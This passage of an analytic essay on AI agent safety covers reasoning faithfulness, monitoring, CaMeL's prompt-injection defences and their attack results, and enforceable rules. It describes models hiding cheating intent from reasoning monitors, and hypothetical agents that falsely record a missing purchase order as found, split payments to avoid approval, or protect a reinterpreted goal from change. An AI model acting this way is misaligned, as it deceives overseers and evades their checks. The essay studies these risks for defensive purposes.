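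Wang found that agents almost always carry out the decision they state. When models put their poker decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it only 0.7% to 1.8% of the time. When a simple program searched the free text for a decision instead, the measured contradiction rate was 22% to 26%, mainly because the program picked up options that the model had mentioned and rejected. This suggests an easy improvement to scaffolds: require a labelled decision and have code compare it with the action. But the comparison can't detect decisions that don't follow from the reasoning, which Haiku often made.

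Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied how a decision forms as GPT-OSS-20B reasons about moves in a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. At many points in the reasoning, they made the model choose a move immediately. Early on, it assigned a 35% probability to the move it eventually made, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. By the last quarter of the reasoning, that probability had risen to 92%, so the model had clearly not chosen its move before it started writing.

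However, the model had usually settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues identified 753 decisions in which the model explicitly committed to a move in its text. In 99.87% of them, its preference had settled before it stated the move, typically 523 tokens earlier. Some of the reasons in the second half may therefore justify the choice rather than produce it.

The text still had a strong effect on the choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it gave the move that matched that reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and its original move only 13% to 17%. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the preferred move if the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time if the probability was at least 95%. But in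 three cases, the model correctly wrote that a wall blocked its path and then tried to walk into it.

These results come from one small model in a very simple world. They suggest that written reasoning is a partial account of the decision rather than a story made up afterwards. It is useful evidence for a monitor, but a plan that looks harmless doesn't prove that the agent is harmless.

Training can weaken this evidence. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which one model monitored another's reasoning for signs of cheating. Under too much optimisation pressure, the monitored model learned to cheat while hiding its intent. But developers can also train models to make their reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training stage that focuses on the reasoning that reveals least about the output.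 This stage helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, even in models whose reasoning had not already deteriorated.

So the readability of an agent depends heavily on how developers train its model. In the 2023 argument, it came from the architecture, which people could check by reading the program. A scaffold can store every sentence without error even if some are misleading. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents can save unfaithful reasoning to memory and carry it into later steps.

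### Dividing the work into roles

Eric Drexler's role architectures offer a different reason to break an agent into parts. Separate model calls propose plans, evaluate them, carry them out and revise them as results arrive, while people choose which plan to follow. Each call does one limited task and keeps nothing afterwards unless the program saves it. A short task can produce even a long-term plan, so no part of the system needs a lasting goal of its own.

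In the invoice example, one call could draft payments, another could compare them with orders, and a third could explain any discrepancy to the accountant, who decides. The same model could fill every role with a different prompt, so adding roles takes little extra work. The proposal is meant to work with models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes. This requires keeping the stakes of each proposed action low and carrying out plans in stages, so that people can review the results and change course.

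Critics worry that models writing to each other in English will start to encode information that human readers can't see, and that further training will make this worse. Defenders of role architectures accept that people may not understand every message the models exchange while developing a plan. They argue that people need to understand only the plan itself, which has to consist of concrete actions. This seems more realistic than relying on faithful reasoning throughout, since a proposed payment is easier to check than the process that led to it.

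The design still needs evaluators that catch the proposers' mistakes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a related safeguard, in which an agent acts only if, say, ten copies of its model recommend the same plan. This would help against random errors, but the copies would share any hidden goal or blind spot, an extreme case of the overlap that Yang found between model judges. Memory notes that pass from one task to the next can also rebuild the persistent agent that the design was supposed to avoid. Keeping those notes readable would help, though it might make the system less capable.

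### An agent that rethinks its goal

Even an honest agent with a readable goal might come to interpret that goal differently. Training on long tasks encourages models to check what each subtask is for, since an agent that loses track wastes effort. Suppose an agent has finished sorting product reviews into real and fake. It checks why it was sorting them and finds that the user wants to know whether the product is good. The worry is that a more reflective agent will also examine why it is doing what the user wants.

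No file contains the answer, because the tendency to follow users comes from training. The agent would have to infer its deeper goal from its own behaviour and what it knows about how developers made it. It might conclude that it should be helpful in the way they intended. But it might instead decide that "helpfulness" means following any text in its prompt, whether or not a person wrote it, or that preventing harm requires controlling people. It could also reason about situations far from its training, such as what its goals would imply if it ran the world. Once it had settled on an interpretation, it might try to protect that interpretation from change.

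This scenario is speculative. Developers train models to follow users' goals, and a model with good behavior may well settle on good goals after reflection. The person who described the scenario considers the outcome very hard to predict and, as of September 2025, had found no experiment that tested it directly. Written memory offers some protection because people could notice a new interpretation that the agent saved. They would be less likely to notice one that the model reached anew in each run.

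Preventing an agent from ever reinterpreting its goals would create a different danger. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent that mines the seabed with no human contact and discovers intelligent life that the mining harms. They admit there is a real danger that it would keep mining, though they think a human might do the same. To stop, the agent would have to conclude that the people who told it to extract minerals wouldn't want it to do so here. The argument for written goals relies on this ability to look past the literal wording, but a model that has it would probably sometimes use it in ways its users would reject.

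### Easier alignment and easier misuse

In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) grants that language agents are easier to align but argues that this could make them more dangerous. If a developer can give an agent a good goal by writing a sentence, a criminal or a hostile government can give it a bad one just as easily. Yum argues that such groups have strong incentives to do so and that the resulting harm probably outweighs the benefits. Careless or misinformed people could cause harm in the same way. Yum adds that the mere belief that alignment has become easy could encourage people to build harmful systems.

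In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini accepts that there may be a trade-off but doesn't accept that language agents make things worse overall. Yum weighs a list of good outcomes from aligned AI, such as cancer detection, against bad ones, such as surveillance. Kirk-Giannini points out that most of these would follow from progress in AI whether or not anyone solved alignment. The comparison should therefore be based on how much adopting language agents changes the likelihood of each outcome. Yum's list also omits catastrophic loss of control, the outcome language agents are supposed to make less likely.

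Yum suggests that misalignment is often harmless, and gives examples such as translation software that garbles a name. Kirk-Giannini replies that the worry is about advanced agents that competently pursue unintended goals, not simple systems that malfunction.

Kirk-Giannini seems right about the comparison. By the earlier numbers, the smaller cuts lower the chance of losing control from about 10% to 1.9%. If a misuse catastrophe would be equally bad, language agents would have to raise its probability by about eight percentage points to cancel that benefit. A much smaller increase would be enough if written goals do less for alignment than the two philosophers hoped. Yum's point about belief would then be more serious, because people could build more dangerous systems while wrongly believing they know how to control them.

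In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider both misalignment and misuse severe risks, but argue that alignment methods need not, in principle, increase misuse. A goal file alone can't avoid that increase, because whoever controls the file can rewrite the goal.

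## What an enforced rule guarantees and what it leaves open

An enforced rule, unlike a goal written in a file, works even if the model doesn't follow it. If code rejects every payment to a supplier who isn't on the approved list, such a payment fails whether the model misread the invoice, followed a hidden instruction or attempted it to clear its queue. Some researchers conclude that safety is mainly a property of the system around a model, and that developers should put most of their effort there.

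### Safety as a property of the system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case in *AI safety is not a model property* with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. A phishing email can match an ordinary deadline reminder word for word. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses are a better defence because they check the link itself.

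The invoice agent has a similar problem when it receives a letter saying that a supplier has changed banks. A thief's letter may read the same as the supplier's, so better training can't fully solve the problem. A program can compare the new account number with one that an employee confirmed by phone.

Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, goes further and treats the model as part of the agent's environment. The agent is a fixed program that requests output from the model, runs a check called a guard, and moves on only if the output passes. If the output fails, the program adds the error message to the prompt and tries again. If each attempt passes with probability at least ε, the chance that R attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)^R, which is about 6% for ε = 0.5 and four attempts. A better model needs fewer attempts, but its output must still pass the same guard.

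Thompson tested this on small coding models. StarCoder2 never wrote a working password checker on its first attempt in 50 trials, but it succeeded in 66% of trials when a guard ran tests and returned the errors.

Together, these arguments make a strong case for enforcing rules in code. Whether an action does harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have but code close to the action can check. The check also stays in force when the company replaces the model. Engineers in other fields already work this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

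However, the phishing argument is about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They also don't think work on models is useless. An agent often has the context that the email writer lacked. If the invoice agent can see that a purchase order is missing and records it as found anyway, the problem isn't a lack of information. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the way people deploy it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much the code can do.

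### Which rules a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) derives a limit on what code can enforce by watching a program and stopping it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the invoice agent's rule engine both work this way. Such a monitor has a record of past actions and the next proposed action, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

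Call the sequence of an agent's actions a run, and write P(σ) for "run σ obeys the rule". A monitor can enforce the rule only if:

- the rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs
- nothing the agent does later can repair a violation, so if P(τ) is false for a partial run τ, P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ
- every violation shows at a definite step, so if P(σ) is false, P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some finite i.

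Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property. The term means only that some specified thing never happens, whether or not that thing is dangerous. Three rules a company might want for its invoice agent give very different results when checked against these conditions.

| Rule | Does a violation show at a definite step? | What a monitor can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay an unlisted supplier | Yes, when the agent requests the payment | The whole rule |
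| Pay every honest supplier eventually | No, because the agent could still pay later | That the agent does nothing else until it pays |
| Do not mislead the user | Often not, because it depends on what the user comes to believe | That the agent reports "paid" only when the bank's record agrees |

A monitor cannot enforce "pay every honest supplier eventually" because no record, however long, proves a violation. If an invoice has waited 90 days, the agent could still pay it on day 91. Rules that require something to happen at some point are called liveness properties. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

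If the company set a 30-day deadline, a violation would show on a definite day. A monitor that can only stop the agent still couldn't enforce the deadline, because time passes even when the agent is stopped. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extends the theory to such cases by separating events a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe. Code could make the payment itself on day 30, but it would then be spending money rather than blocking payments, and it would need its own way of telling which suppliers are honest.

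"Do not mislead the user" is even harder to enforce. "I have processed all the invoices" may be true and still mislead someone who takes "processed" to mean "paid". The rule also doesn't seem to be about single runs, which is a logical obstacle to enforcing it. Schneider explains that a ban on leaking information isn't a rule about single runs, because whether a secret influenced an output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Misleading someone means causing a false belief, so it seems to require a similar comparison with what they would otherwise have believed.

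Developers usually still use a model when they need a judgement about meaning. O'Neill wants deterministic code to surround every generative model. In the resulting design, code tests whether a generated program runs, but the model then judges whether the program's results agree with the written documentation.

Enforceable rules combine well. Several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, and adding another never breaks a rule already in force. Filters that each miss some harmful actions can't guarantee this, since they may all miss some of the same ones. The drawback is that blocking more actions never breaks a rule of this kind, so an agent that does nothing complies with all of them. A perfect compliance score therefore means little without a measure of how much work the agent still does.

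### The conditions of a guarantee

Even an enforceable rule holds only if developers connect the monitor to the agent properly. Schneider's analysis assumes all of the following:

- Every relevant action passes through the check. If the invoice agent can also send money through a refund tool that skips the rule engine, the supplier list gives no protection there. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".
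- The agent can't alter the check. An agent that can edit the supplier list can add a supplier and then pay it, and the rule engine will work exactly as written.
- The data that the check uses are true. The $10,000 threshold fails if the model misreads the amount.
- The test always finishes with a yes or a no. "Is this supplier on the list?" does, but nobody has a procedure that settles "Would a careful accountant approve this?" in every case.
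- The monitor can stop the action in time. A check that runs after the bank has sent the money can only report the violation.

Enforced rules are attractive mainly because none of these conditions is about the model's dispositions. Companies have checked conditions like these for ordinary software for decades. The remaining risk depends on whether the conditions hold, and an agent that looks for ways around obstacles is much more likely to find a gap in them than ordinary software is.

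### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses enforced rules to defend against prompt injection. It consists of two language models and an interpreter, ordinary code that runs a program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how it works. Suppose an employee asks the system to pay the furniture supplier's latest invoice.

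1. The planning model reads the employee's request and a description of the tools, but no invoices or emails. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account and pays.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and fetches the invoice. It stores the text under a label recording that it came from outside, and doesn't show it to the planning model.
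3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
4. The interpreter labels the amount as coming from the invoice, and anything it calculates from the amount inherits that label. Labels also record who may read each piece of data.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the invoice can fool the second model, but it can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model finished the plan before either model read the invoice. The instruction can still change the amount, which the labels and policies are meant to address.

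The example also shows why the protection can make a system less useful. A policy that denies any payment whose amount came from an outside document would block the attack, but it would also block every genuine invoice, because the amount is always in the invoice.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which outside text may contain planted instructions. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL originally completed 67% of tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the original evaluation recorded two successful injections. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document requested, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the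 attacker's text, and the automatic scoring counted this as a successful attack.

Later evaluations found lower completion rates. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the other 48, the system permitted the plan, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted. The researchers expect stronger planning models to make fewer of these mistakes.

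Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on and off, which separates the effect of the policies from that of the two-model design. Adding up their results gives:

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
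| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Even without any policies, planning before reading outside text stopped nearly all the attacks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the task. Adding the policies stopped the last few successful attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. These figures are rough because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times. Whether the policies are worth having depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. A bank might accept fewer completed tasks to prevent a large fraudulent transfer, but a company that uses an agent to sort newsletters probably wouldn't accept that loss for the sake of security.

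Garby and colleagues built an agent that avoids most of this loss by having the planning model mark in advance which outside data the plan may trust. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both using the altered payment document. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to mark data as trusted, that attack failed, but so did genuine requests to pay what a document says. If the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions, labels can't show whether the document is trustworthy. Someone has to judge that, and in this design a language model does so while writing the plan.

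CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a desktop, and reports model fees of $5.40 for a set of 17 tasks, or $11.57 with an extra consistency check. The loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found this trend in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* for a version of CaMeL that they built for groups of agents. They built it because the original guarantee can fail when one agent passes work to another.

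### What CaMeL leaves out

The labels protect the system only if they follow the data everywhere. Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's interpreter treated outside data as trusted, and others where a secret could influence an output that the interpreter treated as public. CaMeL came with no proof that its tracking was complete. They wrote their own interpreter and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels constrain what untrusted data can influence. The proof assumes that developers label each source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool, and it doesn't cover data that a plan deliberately marks as trusted.

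The plan itself can also break the separation of plans from data. In one test, the planning model was asked to follow a file's instructions exactly, and it wrote a plan that let the file's contents determine which tools ran. An attack then succeeded with the policies off.

Other harms fall outside CaMeL's design. It trusts the user's request, as Tallam and Miller point out, although a user may be malicious or may have pasted in text from someone else. It also doesn't check what the agent tells people. A summary might repeat a planted instruction to forward a file, and an employee might then follow it. The timing or number of an agent's actions can also reveal secrets, even when each action is allowed.

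More importantly for alignment, these benchmarks measure only resistance to outsiders. CaMeL relies on the planning model to write a plan that serves the user. A model strongly disposed to finish tasks could write a plan that records a missing purchase order as found and then pays the invoice. The labels might not help, because the false entry comes from the planning model rather than an outside document. In Nikolaou and colleagues' labelling scheme, values that the planning model writes into the plan count as trusted.

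Their extension of CaMeL does offer some protection against bad plans. Before the plan runs, a program called a model checker explores every path through it and tests rules about the whole sequence, such as "if the agent opens a ticket, it must later resolve it or pass it on". The checker can handle rules about what must eventually happen because it examines every path in advance, whereas Schneider's monitors watch a single run as it unfolds. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path and the planning model tries to repair the plan.

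Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with seven unsafe plans for an agent that responds to security alerts. One plan cut a computer off from the network without human approval, and another never cut it off at all. The checker caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison favoured the checker. But no attacker was involved, so the result is more relevant to misbehaviour by the model than most of the evidence on CaMeL is. A similar rule could require every payment plan to look up the purchase order first.

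This kind of checking needs a complete plan in advance, whereas an agent like Codex chooses each step after getting the result of the last one. It also confirms only that the plan calls the right tool, and the call may still fail. Facts that emerge during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file, need a separate check at that point.

### A solver for running plans

Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRun*, give code a larger role. Their system writes training schedules for runners. A language model translates the runner's request into settings, such as which day should be a rest day, and a deterministic solver then builds the schedule. The solver can produce only schedules that obey five rules:

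- no more than two hard sessions a week
- no hard sessions on consecutive days
- a maximum distance for each week
- no single day with more than half of the week's distance
- no more than a tenth of the week's distance in hard sessions.

They compared the solver with two alternatives on 400 combinations of a request and a runner. In one, the prompt stated the rules and the model wrote the schedule directly. In the other, the model could write and run its own planning code. The safety scores were:

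| Model | Prompt only | Model writes its own code | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 96.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

"Safety" here means the share of schedules that obey the five rules that the solver enforces, so the 100% score confirms that the solver works as designed. It doesn't show that fewer runners got hurt, since nobody ran the schedules. A schedule with no running would obey every rule. So would one that assigned a 20 km run to someone with a sprained ankle in a 40 km week, if the weekly maximum allowed that total.

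Schedules could obey the rules and still match the runner's request. A language model graded the match, and the average score was 81.5 out of 100 with the solver, 80.3 when models wrote their own code and 69.2 with prompting alone. But Chen and colleagues included only requests that the rules could satisfy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a runner asks for something the rules forbid. They took the rules from a coach's rules of thumb and say the rules may need adjusting.

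If the rules do prevent injuries, the solver is valuable for the weaker models. With only the prompt, Qwen broke at least one rule in 38% of its schedules. GPT-5 did so in about one schedule in 400, so the solver had almost nothing to correct. Most of the average improvement came from letting models write code, which cut the share of schedules that broke a rule from 20.9% to 2.4%. The solver removed the rest, and it was the only method that eliminated violations for every model.

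### The specification gap

The runner with the sprained ankle is an example of a specification gap. Lawyers have long argued about such gaps between a rule's wording and its purpose. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, which a judge has to decide. Lon Fuller replied that cases within the core can be doubtful too. If veterans want to mount a military truck in the park as a memorial, the truck is certainly a vehicle, but the people who wrote the rule may not have wanted to keep it out.

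Turning the rule into code removes doubt about how it applies, but the answers can still be wrong. A programmer might define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. The code would then give a definite answer every time, but it would turn away an ambulance and admit a horse and cart. The programmer has to settle unusual cases in advance, probably without having thought of them, whereas a judge can consider each one when it arrives.

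Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the goals that people give AI systems to incomplete contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every situation, and because describing even the foreseeable ones would cost too much. They still work fairly well between people because law and custom fill the gaps, but a machine that has only the written terms can't rely on law and custom in this way. For example, a worker hired to carry boxes across a room knows not to knock over a vase in the way, even though the contract has no term about vases.

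Moving a rule out of the prompt and into code has a drawback, because a rule engine has no common sense. A language model has learned a great deal about the world and what employers usually want, so it may apply a stated rule sensibly in a case that nobody foresaw. But it may also ignore the rule, which a rule engine never does. Using both can help, provided that the company doesn't treat everything the engine allows as approved.

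Suppose the invoice agent receives a $12,000 invoice and makes two payments of $6,000. The company set its $10,000 approval threshold because it wants someone to review large purchases, but each payment is below the threshold, so the rule engine allows both without review. The agent did not necessarily intend to avoid the accountant. The supplier may have asked for two instalments, or the agent may have tried smaller amounts after the engine held its first request.

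The company could instead require approval once payments to one supplier pass $10,000 within seven days. A monitor can enforce this if it keeps a running total.

| Case | Limit on each payment | Limit on each supplier over seven days | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 invoice, two payments on one day | Pays | Holds the second | Hold |
| $12,000 invoice, two payments eight days apart | Pays | Pays | Hold |
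| Two separate $6,000 orders in one week | Pays | Holds the second | Pay |

The new rule fixes the first case, misses the second and gets the third wrong. A longer period would catch more split payments but also delay more genuine orders. The company could instead add up payments by purchase order, which would get all three cases right as long as the order numbers were correct. But if the model reads those numbers from the invoices, the rule depends on the model again. Each refinement brings the rule closer to what the company wants but usually requires more information, which someone or something has to supply accurately.

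A language model that writes the rules can get them wrong. In a second experiment, Thompson had models write tests from a specification and then write a program to pass them. A seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder had produced a working password checker in all 50 trials with supplied tests as the guard, but it never succeeded on a similar task with tests it had written itself. Many of the models' tests for this task were wrong, for instance about the order in which error messages should appear, so correct programs could fail them. Thompson concedes that the agent "is only as reliable as the guard function itself" and recommends having a person review the tests first.

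A guard can also be too lenient, and retries then make its mistakes matter more. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and wrong in a way that the guard misses with probability q. If the program keeps trying until something passes, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

q / (p + q)

With p = 50% and q = 2%, about 4% of accepted outputs are wrong. On a harder task where p is 5% and q is still 2%, the share rises to 29%. The guard accepts a wrong output in the same share of attempts in both cases, but fewer attempts at the harder task produce correct outputs.

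### Whether people can find and fix the gaps

Defenders of enforced rules can reply that people can at least inspect and correct a written rule. Once the accountant discovers the two $6,000 payments, anyone who reads the rule can see that it applies to each payment separately. If a model had approved the payments on its own judgement, nobody could be sure why, and further training might fix this case while changing the model's behaviour in others.

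A company can also test a correction before using it, for example by running the seven-day rule on last year's payments and counting how many split invoices it would have caught and how many genuine orders it would have delayed. Schneider notes that people can analyse formal rules with existing verification tools or run them on different scenarios. This is a substantial advantage over a gap hidden in a model's weights, and Ding and Wang prefer a checker whose errors people can measure for a similar reason.

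However, people mostly find the mistakes they look for, and a missing case is harder to notice than a contradiction between two written rules. Robodebt went ahead even though officials could read its one-line formula. Rules also get harder to review as they accumulate. CaMeL needs a policy for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies that nobody audits centrally. They recommend shared rules in a simpler language, which should make review easier, but a mistake in a shared rule would affect every tool that uses it.

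The value of being able to correct a rule also depends on how quickly someone notices the gap. The expected loss before a correction is roughly

rate of harmful actions × damage from each × time until someone fixes the rule

If the agent splits one invoice a week and each case costs the company $3,000 on average, a review every four weeks limits the loss to about $12,000, while a yearly review allows about $156,000. The same rule with the same gap is therefore much safer in a company that frequently compares its payments with what it ordered.

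So the reply works well for harms that are frequent, visible and small enough to survive, which include most of the harms an invoice agent could cause. It is much weaker when a single action could do irreversible damage. A company can't wait for that kind of failure to reveal the gap, so it has to find the gap in advance or withhold the tool.

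## Whether a model's safe behaviour carries over into a scaffold

To find a gap in its scaffold's rules before it causes damage, a company has to anticipate what its model will try to do. Developers publish safety scores, but these mostly come from tests in which the model answers questions without tools or a scaffold. If the scores predicted behaviour inside an agent, the company could pick a safe model and write rules only for the remaining failures. Researchers have tested whether safe behaviour carries over by giving the same model the same or similar requests with and without a scaffold. In some comparisons the scaffold made almost no difference, while in others models used tools to do what they had refused to do in conversation.

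### The same questions in four set-ups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 2,617 benchmark questions to six leading models, in the versions available in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered in four set-ups:

- a direct call, with one question and one answer
- ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons and can use a calculator, a notepad and a search of its own prompt before it answers
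- a critic, where a second call to the same model reviews the answer for unsafe, biased or false content and the first can then revise it
- map-reduce, where the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls known as workers answer them, and a final call combines the results.

This produced 60,112 scored answers after exclusions. The four benchmarks define "safe" quite differently.

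| Benchmark | What counts as a safe answer | Direct calls | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The true option rather than a popular misconception | 83.5% | −19.3 points |
| BBQ | The option the passage supports rather than a stereotype | 90.8% | About −8 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones | 74.5% | +8.4 points |
| Sycophancy | An opinion that doesn't just follow the user's | 33.8% | +0.4 points |

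Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as negligible, and both scaffolds were within that margin. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, which is 7.3 points lower than direct calls, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

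Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. In map-reduce, the call that split the question received the answer options but usually left them out of the sub-questions. If a question asked which of four statements about lightning was true, a worker might receive only "How does lightning form?" Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found markers of answer options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step. The markers reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers. The final call received the original question with its options, but it had to choose an option using answers from workers that had rarely received the options themselves.

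To measure how much the missing answer options mattered, Gringras gave them back to every worker and reran 200 TruthfulQA and BBQ questions on five of the models. Together, the models gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000 with direct calls, 681 with map-reduce, and 784 with map-reduce when the workers had the options. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the loss overall, but the share varied by model: 91% for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama.

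Other tests also suggest that missing information causes the loss. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a software library for agents, lost only 4 points, and its workers received the original question as well. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the loss.

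Much of the 7.3-point fall therefore comes from a change in what the benchmark measured. With direct calls, the models chose between options, whereas with map-reduce, workers answered different questions and a final call tried to match their answers to the options. A lower TruthfulQA score under these conditions is poor evidence that a model has become less honest.

The result still matters, because a company that used this scaffold for similar questions would get the extra wrong answers whatever caused them. A worker could miss a safety condition in the same way, for example by drafting a payment without being told that the payment requires a matching order.

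Gringras also compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions on five models. When the models had to write their own answers, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the share of correct answers fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because code marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open-ended ones.

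This makes the map-reduce result more puzzling. If open-ended questions tend to raise safety scores, map-reduce can't lower them just by removing the answer options from the workers' questions. Scores may fall because the final call has to fit the workers' answers into a fixed set of options, or because a sub-question omits part of the passage. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

The scoring method can itself change the measured effect of a scaffold. Gringras rechecked five exploratory findings, replacing the language model that had judged the answers with a simple program that searches for refusal wording. Using the program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of them. For example, one measure of DeepSeek's behaviour under a scaffold fell by 14.2 points with the program's scoring but rose by 3.6 with the judge model's. An apparent safety difference between two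 scaffolds may therefore only reflect how well the scoring method handles each one's style of output.

### Opposite effects on different models

The average change on the sycophancy benchmark under map-reduce was close to zero, but only because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

| Model | Direct calls | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
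| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Gemini is missing because another version of the model had answered those questions. The other five models ranged from 11% to 49% with direct calls, but four of them fell between 29.8% and 33.4% under map-reduce. The splitting procedure may have affected the result more than each model's own tendency to agree with users.

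Gringras looked for a mechanism in the sub-questions. When they repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer agreed with the user 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions contained such details, but only a quarter of Llama's did. This is a correlation, and the final call received the user's full message in either case, so the details may not have caused the difference.

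The critic's effects on individual benchmarks were also larger than its average effect suggests. On BBQ questions where the passage gave the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.1 points. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the reviewer's instructions. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models more often answered that the passage didn't contain the answer, even when it did. Mild instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points. The wording of the instructions therefore mattered more than the number of calls.

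Gringras estimates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. This is a good reason not to attribute every difference in safety scores to scaffolding, but it doesn't make the scaffold unimportant. The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, with a 57-point gap between BBQ and sycophancy, and scoring each answer as either safe or unsafe produces a lot of variation from question to question. A 7-point fall in one of four set-ups would account for only about half a percent of that variation, even though a company might care about it a great deal.

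Gringras also concludes that a single overall safety score can't support a decision to release a model. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the plausible range was 0 to 0.88.

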